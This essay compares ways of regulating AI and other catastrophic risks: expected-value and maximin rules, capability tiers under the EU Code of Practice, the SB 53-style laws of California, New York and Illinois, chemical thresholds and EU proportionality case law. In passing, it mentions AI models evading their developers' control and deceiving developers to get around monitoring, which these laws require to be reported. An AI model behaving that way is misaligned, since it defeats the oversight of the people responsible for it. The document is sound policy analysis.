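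Suppose a company wants to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once they are public, nobody can recall them. Publication brings benefits of €100 million a year for two years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model significantly helps attackers, in which case publication causes €1.2 billion of damage in the second year. A year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous.

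Publish now: €100 million + €100 million − (0.1 × €1.2 billion) = €80 million

Never publish: €0

Test first, then publish only if safe: 0.9 × €100 million = €90 million

An analyst who compared only the first two options would publish at once. Testing first is worth €10 million more, even though it gives up the first year's benefits. If the company could withdraw the weights after a year, publishing now would be worth €190 million and there would be no reason to wait.

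Waiting is not always the better choice. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent, publishing now would be worth €140 million and testing first only €95 million. The option value of waiting also depends on how informative the tests are. If a year of testing produced a result as vague as that of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the company would learn little, and most of that value would disappear.

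Regulation can be irreversible too. Weitzman notes that the buildup of greenhouse gases may prove irreversible and hugely expensive, but that massive investment in clean technology may also prove partly unnecessary, and nobody can recover the money. A ban on a type of AI model could break up research teams that never re-form. A regulator considering a safeguard against Harm B therefore has to compare the permanent damage from acting too late with the unrecoverable losses from acting too soon.

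Harm A is easier to handle in this respect. A platform can switch off night-time notifications for six months, measure how minors sleep, and switch them back on if their sleep doesn't improve. Such a trial is easy to reverse and produces the missing information, so option value is a reason to start it now.

### Sunstein's principles and the maximin rule

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later led the White House office that reviews federal regulations, turned these ideas into proposals for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposed that governments pay extra to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later, as in the example of the weights. For catastrophic harm, he proposed special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because people often underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and partly because politicians tend to delay when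 the costs are immediate and the benefits come long after they have left office.

Both reasons are compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because they explain why people do the calculation badly. A third reason is that sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. Regulators then cannot multiply probability by loss, and Sunstein considered another rule, maximin, under which they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

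Suppose a safeguard costing €5 billion a year would eliminate Harm B. The worst outcome is a loss of €1 trillion without the safeguard and a cost of €5 billion with it, so maximin favours the safeguard regardless of the catastrophe's probability. At the assumed probability of 1 in 1,000, cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard because it costs five times the expected harm.

Maximin would also favour a safeguard costing €900 billion against a one-in-a-billion risk. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who lived by maximin would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. The rule also cannot value a partial safeguard. If a measure halves the probability of Harm B, the worst outcome is still the catastrophe, plus the cost of the measure, so maximin would reject the measure even if it cost one euro. This is a serious limitation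 because most real safeguards are partial.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein described the maximin rule as generally bad for regulation and looked for conditions in which it might still be attractive. In some of them, the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also justify eliminating it. Maximin is needed only when the tail is heavy or the probability is truly unknown, and even then high costs or large lost benefits can count against it. He added that new technologies may offer a small chance of enormous gains, which a regulator looking only at the worst case would ignore.

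Harm B does not clearly meet the condition of unknown probability, because the surveys, trials and incident counts described earlier do give a range, though a very wide one. A regulator who can say that the probability is probably below 1 in 100 knows enough to reject a €900 billion safeguard.

### Official guidance in the United States and the EU

US federal agencies analyse major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version has no separate method for catastrophes. It tells agencies to calculate expected values and generally to assume risk neutrality, meaning indifference between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. On that assumption, Harm A and Harm B are equally bad. For rules with yearly economic effects above $1 billion, agencies must also formally analyse the uncertainty using probabilities,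 and a worst-case estimate is not an adequate substitute. The circular also recognises option value, so an agency may consider deferring a decision if waiting would reduce the uncertainty and some of the costs are irreversible.

OMB issued a new version in November 2023, which gave agencies more room to account for risk aversion. It also replaced the standard discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent with 2 per cent. A discount rate reduces the value of costs and benefits the further away they are. For a €1 trillion catastrophe that is certain to happen in 100 years, the difference is very large:

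| Discount rate | Value today of preventing the loss |
|---|---|
| 2% | €138 billion |
| 3% | €52 billion |
| 7% | €1.2 billion |

Discounting doesn't favour Harm A over Harm B, because their expected losses fall in the same years. It matters when a safeguard costs money now and the danger is decades away. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, with its higher discount rates and its presumption of risk neutrality. The 2003 version does allow agencies to test a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

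The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines of November 2021 cover the Commission's own proposals and give analysts a freer choice of method. An impact assessment compares the options by effectiveness, efficiency and coherence. Analysts may use cost-benefit analysis or score each option on several separate scales. They should quantify effects where they can and describe the others in words. The accompanying toolbox recommends a discount rate of 3 per cent.

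Both sets of guidance are for public authorities preparing rules. They don't bind a platform assessing Harm A under the DSA or an AI provider assessing Harm B under the Code of Practice. Neither the DSA nor the Code requires these companies to assign the harm a monetary value.

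## Duties triggered by severity instead of expected harm

Some laws impose a duty once the possible harm reaches a stated size or is of a stated kind, whatever its estimated probability. Such a rule is called a severity trigger here. Harm A and Harm B have the same expected loss, but a trigger set at 50 deaths covers only B, because A causes no deaths. If B became a hundred times less likely, its expected loss would fall to 100 life-years a year, a hundredth of A's, but the trigger would still cover only B.

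### Capability tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk, but those estimates alone don't determine whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, providers must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). For other risks, a provider may choose another criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

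A provider might define three tiers of model capability for biological weapons. A model in the lowest tier can explain textbook biology, one in the middle tier can help a trained biologist solve laboratory problems, and one in the top tier can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The provider must also describe in advance the safeguards each tier requires. If tests show that a model has reached the top tier, the provider needs that tier's safeguards whether it puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A template for such policies from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes a sample tier for cyber offence, which describes a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of a certain sophistication.

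Probability still plays a part. Tiers may include risk estimates as well as capabilities, and the provider must explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which is hard to do without some view of how likely the harm is. Providers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. That estimate can be a probability distribution, but it concerns a capability, so later tests will show whether it was right, which no test can do for an estimate of the probability of a pandemic.

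The safety margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for errors in the capability tests. A model may improve after the assessment, testers may miss some of its capabilities, and users may find ways around its safeguards. A cautious provider would therefore act before a model clearly reaches a tier.

Providers choose their own tiers. CSET considers it critical that they do so in advance, to keep them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. But a provider can still do this by revising its framework, the document that contains the tiers, as long as it records what changed and why and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

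Capability tiers work less well for harmful manipulation than for weapons. A slightly manipulative model with 500 million users could do more harm than a very manipulative one with a thousand users, yet only the second might reach a high tier. The Code lets providers add "other suitable metrics", so they could define tiers partly by the number of users.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Three American states have written numbers into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's AI model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

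- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form without an AI model.

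Under California's SB 53, the size of the possible harm determines which risks a developer must deal with. The law's main duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise the results whenever they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

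Harm B would kill 5,000 times as many people as the threshold requires, so whether the law covers it depends mainly on whether it is foreseeable and material. The law defines neither word. "Foreseeable" probably excludes only dangers nobody could reasonably anticipate, and experts have been forecasting AI-assisted pandemics for years. "Material" might exclude a risk with a negligible probability, but the law sets no numerical cutoff. Even a developer who thought the yearly probability was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would be unwise to leave Harm B out of its framework.

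New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A 1-in-1,000 risk might have failed that test. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the wording with California's definition. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

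Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act's definition is "virtually identical" to the other two. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027. From 2028 they must publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the law's framework and transparency rules. An auditor could find that a company had followed its own framework without checking whether its estimate for a catastrophe was sound.

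All three laws have a lower threshold for reporting incidents. A developer must tell the state if it loses control of a model and one person is injured, even though this is far below 50 deaths. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but it drops to 24 hours in all three states if lives are in imminent danger. These reports could supply some of the precursor counts that assessors now lack.

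### Tonnes of chlorine and classes of pesticide

Chemical safety law has used severity triggers for decades. In 1976 an accident at a factory near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin over the surrounding towns, and the European rules on major accidents are still named after Seveso. The current Seveso directive, from 2012, sets two threshold quantities for each dangerous substance it lists. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, it must also prepare a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan.

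The amount of chlorine a company holds limits how bad a leak could be, and an inspector can check that amount from tanks and delivery records. Companies that hold the same amount have the same basic duties, whether their valves are excellent or rusty. Probability matters later, in the safety report, which must describe possible accidents and either their probability or the conditions in which they could happen. The amount therefore determines who must carry out a full risk assessment.

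A site can't escape by storing slightly less than the limit of several similar substances. The directive divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the results. The lower threshold for anhydrous ammonia, which is also toxic to inhale, is 50 tonnes, so a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia scores

6 ÷ 10 + 25 ÷ 50 = 1.1.

Anything from 1 upwards brings the site under the rules, although neither substance would do so alone.

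EU pesticide law goes further and can refuse approval because of a substance's hazard, which is its capacity to cause harm, rather than its risk, which also depends on how much of it people encounter. Under a 2009 regulation, the EU does not approve an active ingredient classified as a known or presumed cause of genetic mutations, regardless of how much people would be exposed to. Known or presumed causes of cancer or reproductive damage are also refused, unless human exposure is negligible. A narrow exception allows some of the excluded substances for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plants.

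These hazard-based cut-offs spare regulators from estimating the doses people receive on farms and at home across 27 countries. But the classes reflect the strength of the evidence and indicate little about the substance's potency, so a weak carcinogen with conclusive evidence fails at once, while a potent one with thinner evidence can proceed to an ordinary risk assessment. A similar cut-off for AI would prohibit any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, even if only a few trusted laboratories could use it.

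### Harms prohibited by kind

Severity triggers can also cover harms that are common enough to be counted. EU countries must make it a crime to distribute child sexual abuse material, even a single image. Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. This duty applies even if such cases make up only a millionth of the platform's views.

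The EU has now extended this approach to AI. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act will ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented. Once the ban applies, a regulator facing another episode like Grok's won't need to show that the total harm is large before it acts.

A categorical rule works here because each case is serious enough to justify action on its own. It would not work for Harm A, because a ban on anything that takes 17.5 hours a year from a teenager would also prohibit television. Counting serious harms is still useful, because a regulator with limited staff needs to know which service causes most of them.

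### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Some regulators of dangerous sites keep probability in the rule but require it to be lower when an accident could kill more people. They plot N, a number of deaths, against F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. The limit is a line on this chart:

F = L ÷ N^α

L sets how strict the limit is overall, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise.

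*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a single point, at which an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn staff guide for chemical sites, called this the only adopted British criterion of its kind. It extended the point into a line by assuming α is 1, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and L is 0.01. On the Dutch line, the frequency limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so α is 2, and L is 0.001.

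| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |
| 250,000 (Harm B) | 1 in 25 million a year | 1 in 62.5 trillion a year |

Harm B's probability of 1 in 1,000 a year is 25,000 times the extended British limit and 62.5 billion times the Dutch limit. B fails the British test even without the extension, because its 250,000 deaths meet the threshold of "50 or more" and its probability is five times the permitted 1 in 5,000.

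The last row of the table applies both limits far beyond their intended use. HSE's figure starts at 50 deaths, and Harm B is 5,000 times as deadly. Both countries also designed their limits for individual sites, whereas B's probability covers every AI model that could contribute. If ten providers each had a separate British allowance, their combined limit would be 1 in 2.5 million, and B would still be 2,500 times too likely. The Dutch limit for B, 1 in 62.5 trillion, would in effect be a ban, because no provider could demonstrate a probability that low when the chance of an error in its own reasoning would be far higher.

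In practice both limits were less binding than they appeared. The Dutch line is a reference value that local authorities may exceed if they justify it. HSE told inspectors in its guidance not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely "societal", meaning risks that stood out only because many people could die together. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

An α above 1 expresses catastrophe aversion, the preference for spread-out deaths, and it produces extreme valuations when many people die at once. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj converts the slope into money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a death in an accident that kills one person. If α is 2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts as 7 billion francs. At the size of Harm B, each death would count as 1.75 trillion francs, and the whole catastrophe as more than 4,000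 times the yearly output of all countries. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage of large accidents directly instead of hiding it in a slope. In its guidance, HSE also reported doubts about expressing aversion to scale mathematically, and preferred to use the average number of deaths a year to judge whether a site had done enough.

### A contradiction in accident limits

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) makes the more basic objection that such limits are inconsistent, whatever their slope. Two sites that are each exactly at the limit should be exactly at the combined limit when assessed together, but an example in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) shows that they may not be.

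Suppose that accidents killing N or more people may happen no more than 1/N times a year, a far looser limit than any real one but easy to calculate with. A site's score is the largest value, over all sizes of accident, of

actual frequency ÷ permitted frequency.

A score of 1 is just tolerable, and any higher score is intolerable. An accident kills 10 people once every 10 years at the first site and 100 people once every 100 years at the second.

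First site: 0.1 ÷ (1/10) = 1

Second site: 0.01 ÷ (1/100) = 1

Both are just tolerable. Together, they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, and their allowances add up to 0.2.

Together, at 10 deaths: 0.11 ÷ 0.2 = 0.55

Together, at 100 deaths: 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5

The two sites together score 0.55, well below the limit, although neither has any margin when assessed alone. The second site uses little of its allowance for 10-death accidents, and under a joint assessment the first site can use the rest.

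An operator could make two intolerable sites tolerable by having them assessed as one. If accidents at both sites became 50% more frequent, each site would score 1.5 and be intolerable, but together they would score 0.825 and be tolerable. A limit on expected deaths avoids this. If the limit is an average of one death a year per site, each site would cause 1.5 and fail, and together they would cause three against a limit of two and also fail.

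According to Evans and Verlander, the trouble comes from judging a site only by the point where it is worst compared with the line. This resembles the maximin rule, and it ignores the rest of the distribution. Høj shows how much can be missed. Using a line with the same L and α as the extended British one, he compares a site that touches the limit at a single size of accident with a site that touches it at every number of deaths up to about 1,000. The first site causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The second causes

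0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths a year,

7.5 times as many, and the line rates the two as equally acceptable.

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility, which is calculated by giving each possible accident a badness score, multiplying the score by the accident's probability and adding up the results. A regulator averse to catastrophes can give large accidents extra weight in the scores, and the totals for two sites will still always add up to the total for the pair.

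A regulator that never assesses two sites as one can avoid the contradiction in practice, but only if everyone agrees on what counts as one site. For AI, it is far from obvious whether the unit assessed should be a model, a provider or the whole industry. If every model had its own allowance, a provider could take ten times the risk by releasing ten models.

### Why regulators leave probability out

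The strongest reason for a severity trigger is that the probability of harm may be too uncertain to base a legal duty on. If a duty began at a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, a provider that wanted to avoid it could find experts and assumptions to support a lower figure, and a regulator would struggle to prove the provider wrong. A severity trigger removes this incentive to choose a low estimate of the probability.

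Risk estimates can vary a good deal even for chemical plants, where engineers have accident records. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that different models of an accident's consequences can give the same type of plant different levels of risk. The Netherlands responded by standardising its methods, on the view that comparable results matter more than absolutely correct ones. This makes sense for a numerical limit, since otherwise whether a plant passes could depend on the method chosen. But a company can then meet the limit even if the standard method makes every company's estimate wrong in the same direction.

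Triggers are hardest to manipulate when they depend on something an inspector can measure, such as tonnes of chlorine or computing operations, rather than on either kind of estimate. Capability tests fall somewhere in between. A provider could test its model half-heartedly so that it seems less capable, which is one reason the Code requires a safety margin. The severity of an event that has never happened is also open to argument, so a developer could claim that a cyberattack by its model would cause $900 million of damage instead of $1.1 billion.

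Irreversibility is another reason to act before the probability is clear, since nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. But this argument supports early safeguards only for irreversible harms, and $1 billion of property damage is usually reversible because owners can rebuild.

### Cliff edges and uncounted incidents

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes an AI-assisted attack that could seriously injure 50 people but includes one that could seriously injure 51, though there is no important difference between the two. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, which also shows how arbitrary the number is. Sharp thresholds also encourage avoidance, as when a chemical company splits 27 tonnes of chlorine among three sites, with 9 tonnes at each, to stay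 below a threshold.

Any law with a numerical threshold, such as a speed limit or the age of majority, treats cases just above and just below it differently. Regulators can make the change more gradual by setting several levels of duty, as the Seveso directive does with its two thresholds. Splitting the chlorine between sites may also make people safer, because a leak at one site can no longer release all 27 tonnes, whereas splitting the paperwork for a single AI system between two companies would have no such benefit.

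Indifference to probability is a more serious weakness. Suppose a duty costs €10 million a year and makes a catastrophe a tenth less likely. For a catastrophe as costly as Harm B, at €1 trillion, it pays for itself if the yearly probability p is at least 1 in 10,000:

0.1 × p × €1 trillion = €10 million, so p = 1/10,000.

For a loss of €1 billion, close to SB 53's damage threshold, the same duty is worth its cost only if the yearly probability is at least 1 in 10. A trigger that ignores probability can therefore be wasteful for harms just above the threshold, even if it is reasonable for much larger ones.

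Defenders can answer that these are mostly duties to investigate and publish. Under SB 53, one framework covers every catastrophic risk at a company with over $500 million in revenue, so adding another risk takes little extra work, and the company can still consider probability when it decides what to do. This defence works well for SB 53 but is much weaker for the pesticide cut-offs, because crossing a cut-off can itself take a useful product off the market.

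For widespread harms, the most important objection is that incidents below a threshold are never counted together. If an AI model contributed to 20 separate attacks that killed 40 people each, 800 people would die and no incident would reach SB 53's threshold, whereas one attack that killed 51 would. A model that stole $2,000 from each of a million people in unrelated frauds would take $2 billion without causing a $1 billion incident. The earlier version of SB 53 would have covered some such cases because it included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". California later halved the number of victims required but removed the wording that allowed connected incidents to be counted together.

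Restoring those words would cover a poisoner who attacked 20 towns under one plan, but not a thousand unrelated criminals who used the same model, even though their crimes would share a cause. To cover them, a legislature could borrow the Seveso directive's method and set a yearly total, such as 50 deaths from all incidents to which a model materially contributed. Somebody would then have to find and count the incidents and establish what the model contributed to each. Laws on fraud, violence and product safety already apply to many of these incidents, so a statute about catastrophes need not cover everything. But those laws mostly deal with one offender or one defective product at a time, and none of the three state laws requires a developer to add up the smaller harms its model causes.

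## Proportionality and the precautionary principle in EU law

A severity trigger can impose a costly duty before anyone knows how likely the harm is. A company that thinks the duty goes too far can challenge it in the EU courts, which apply two principles. The proportionality principle limits how far a measure may restrict people and businesses to achieve its aim. The precautionary principle allows authorities to act before science has established a risk. A measure against Harm A or Harm B would probably have to satisfy both principles, because the size of A and the probability of B are uncertain.

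### The three steps of the proportionality test

In 1988 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned certain hormones that farmers used to fatten livestock. Companies that made and sold veterinary medicines challenged the ban. The Court of Justice (1990), the EU's highest court, ruled against them in a case known as *Fedesa*, and held that a ban on an economic activity must pass three steps:

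1. *Suitability:* the measure must be appropriate for achieving a legitimate aim.
2. *Necessity:* if several measures are appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous.
3. *Balance:* the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

The companies argued that inspectors could not enforce the ban, because all meat contains natural hormones, and that it would create a black market. They also said that labels and consumer information would have been enough, and that the ban would cost them too much. The judges replied that inspectors could use methods other than testing meat, that lawmakers were entitled to think labels would not achieve the same aims, and that those aims were important enough to justify heavy losses for some traders.

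The balancing step resembles a cost-benefit comparison, but judges do not convert the two sides into money. They weigh the importance of the aim against the burden, which leaves room to disagree about how much a disaster's low probability should reduce the importance of preventing it.

### Lighter review of laws, closer review of limits on rights

The judges in *Fedesa* applied the three steps less strictly than the wording suggests. Lawmakers had wide discretion in agricultural policy, so the court would strike down the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. EU courts now review many laws this way when lawmakers have had to make political choices and complex technical assessments. According to the Max-EuP 2012 encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality*, critics have objected since the 1990s that such light review neglects the balancing step and gives individual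 rights too little protection.

Laws that limit fundamental rights can face closer scrutiny. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and must genuinely serve a general interest or protect other people's rights. How closely judges review a law depends on which right it limits and how seriously.

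In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to store records of nearly everyone's communications for at least six months. The Court agreed that fighting terrorism and organised crime was extremely important, but held that this did not by itself make the storage necessary, since the directive covered people with no connection to any crime. A government that wanted to read every conversation with an AI model to prevent Harm B would face the same objection, however many lives were at stake.

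### What Zalando and Amazon decided

Two online retailers have challenged their designation as very large platforms under the DSA. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the first ruling, by the lower of the two EU courts. The main dispute was over how many of Zalando's more than 83 million monthly users should count. The company said only about 30 million, because the rules cover only the part of the site where outside sellers offer goods. Zalando could not show which users had seen those goods, so the judges held that the Commission could count everyone. The court also rejected the argument that the rules were disproportionate, because a marketplace of that size could be used to sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population.

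In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the DSA's duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, since they can be expensive and technically difficult. But it applied the lighter proportionality review, under which a law is not unlawful merely because a less restrictive option exists. This leaves little of the necessity step. The court still examined Amazon's alternatives, such as leaving marketplaces out of the rules, and found that none would have worked as well.

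In the same judgment, the court reviewed limits on Amazon's other rights somewhat differently. The DSA requires Amazon to offer product recommendations that do not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This limits the company's commercial expression, but the judges again gave lawmakers wide latitude. They were stricter about Amazon's duties to publish information on advertisements and share data with researchers, which affect its right to keep business information confidential. They asked whether another method could be equally effective and less intrusive, then weighed the aim of these duties against the interference with that right. Amazon lost here too, partly because it had not proposed an alternative that would protect consumers equally well.

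Amazon had also argued that marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The General Court replied that the DSA concerns risks to society that could affect a significant part of the population, whether or not the companies depend on one another. It added that even a perfect record of checking products would not rule out future harm to many people. An AI provider could expect a similar answer if it argued that none of its models had ever contributed to a catastrophe.

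Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, compares this approach to EU financial regulation. He argues that in both fields lawmakers single out large institutions for preventive duties, and courts give lawmakers wide discretion because the risks are complex and uncertain. The comparison seems fair, but it concerns duties that apply to every very large platform. The judges in *Amazon* found specific duties of this kind proportionate, including those on recommendations, advertising information and data for researchers. Neither case tested a safeguard that a platform had adopted under Article 35 to reduce a particular harm, such as age checks to protect minors.

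Both retailers have appealed. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists Zalando's six grounds, and Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reports Amazon's challenge. The Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case, even though it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have allowed Amazon to contest some of the DSA's provisions in this way. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on any of these appeals yet.

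### How much evidence precaution requires

The leading precaution cases concern food, medicines and pesticides. In March 1996 British scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease. Nobody had proved that BSE could pass to humans. A week later the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef, presenting the ban as an emergency measure while it examined the situation. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in two judgments of May 1998, ruling that authorities may act without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a health risk are fully apparent.

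In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, set a minimum standard for the evidence authorities need before taking precautionary measures. The EU had withdrawn its approval of virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed to speed growth, for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes the standard. Authorities do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or that its effects would be serious, but they cannot rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified.

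The judges in *Pfizer* also required a scientific risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. The EU's committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had arisen. Lawmakers could depart from that opinion only if they gave reasons and relied on evidence of comparable scientific weight.

In 2002, Artegodan and other makers of appetite suppressants challenged Commission decisions ordering the withdrawal of their drugs. The Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle of EU law, under which health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. To withdraw an approved medicine, however, authorities needed solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubts about its safety or effectiveness. The court annulled the decisions because the experts had adopted a new criterion for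 judging long-term effectiveness without new data about the drugs. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on the narrower ground that the Commission had lacked the power to make the decisions.

*Artegodan* depended on the wording of medicines law, so it does not directly govern AI. Its reasoning would still cause difficulty for a regulator that accepted a model's risks and later banned the model based on the same test results.

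In *Gowan* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld EU restrictions on fenarimol, a fungicide that scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. The EU had approved it for only 18 months and only for a few crops, although earlier assessments were fairly favourable and researchers were still developing the tests for hormonal effects. The court required the authorities to identify the possible harmful effects and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. The authorities may impose objective, non-discriminatory restrictions if the studies remain inconclusive but real harm is likely should the risk materialise.

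That last condition concerns how bad the outcome would be if it happened, not how probable it is. Harm B meets it automatically, because a pandemic that kills 250,000 people is a real harm. The scientific assessment is then the only meaningful test left for such a risk.

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. The European Food Safety Authority had found high risks from some uses and missing data on others. Bayer, which made two of the insecticides, argued that the scientific assessment was inadequate. The Court of Justice ruled against the company in 2021, holding that authorities cannot be expected to complete an exhaustive assessment when the science is still uncertain. It considered the findings of an official scientific review that openly stated its gaps to be sufficient.

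The General Court ruled against Bayer at first instance in 2018, but on the same day it annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, in a case brought by the chemical company BASF. It did so because the Commission had not examined the likely costs and benefits of those restrictions. The Commission had committed itself to such an examination in its February 2000 policy communication on precaution. Under that policy, authorities must start from a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible, and their measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones. They must also compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure when new data appear. They may decide who has to produce the missing evidence.

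Precaution can also be used to argue that a rule is too weak. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion as well as a permission to act. In *Blaise*, the subject of the commentary *Fact or Fiction*, French activists who had damaged weedkiller containers argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide rules did not protect people adequately. The Court of Justice agreed in 2019 that lawmakers must respect the precautionary principle when they write such rules, but it reviewed the rules only for manifest error and found none. Someone who argued that the AI Act does too little about Harm B would face the same light review.

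### Testing a measure against Harm A

Article 35 of the DSA requires platforms to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, tailored to the risks they have found, and to pay particular attention to the effects on fundamental rights. The article lists age verification as one possible measure. The platform first chooses its measures, and the Commission can then object that the platform has done too little.

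Suppose a platform with 100 million users switches off notifications and endless scrolling for minors at night. It could apply the change to everyone who has given an age under 18, or verify every user's age to catch minors who have lied. In a six-month trial, relying on stated ages prevents 40 per cent of Harm A, and verifying ages prevents 50 per cent.

Stated age: 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 life-years saved a year

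Age checks: 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 life-years saved a year

Both versions are clearly suitable, since the trial measured an effect. Necessity is more contested, because a critic of the checks would say that relying on stated ages is much less intrusive. But under the stricter formula in *Amazon*, an alternative makes a measure unnecessary only if it is equally effective, and relying on stated ages is less effective, at 40 per cent against 50. The age checks could therefore pass the necessity step even though they add so little.

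The balance step is the best place to consider this difference. The additional 1,000 life-years amount to 1.75 hours a year for each of the 5 million minors. For this gain, 100 million people have to prove their age, some may then be afraid to read about sensitive subjects, and thieves may steal the records. It would be better for the court to compare these burdens with the 1.75 hours that the checks add, because the platform can obtain the other 80 per cent of the benefit without checking anyone. The checks would then look much harder to justify than if the court compared the burdens with the protection of children in general.

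Whether a measure is necessary also depends on the technology available. Requiring users to upload a passport would fail the necessity step if an app could confirm their age equally well without revealing who they were. In March 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that four pornography sites were failing to protect minors because they only asked visitors to click a button saying they were over 18. The Estonian broadcaster ERR's report *EL süüdistab nelja platvormi suutmatuses takistada laste ligipääsu pornograafiale* adds that the EU was testing an age-check app of this kind in six countries. However, access to pornography is a different harm from lost sleep, and age checks that are proportionate for a site meant only for adults may not be proportionate for one that most teenagers can lawfully use.

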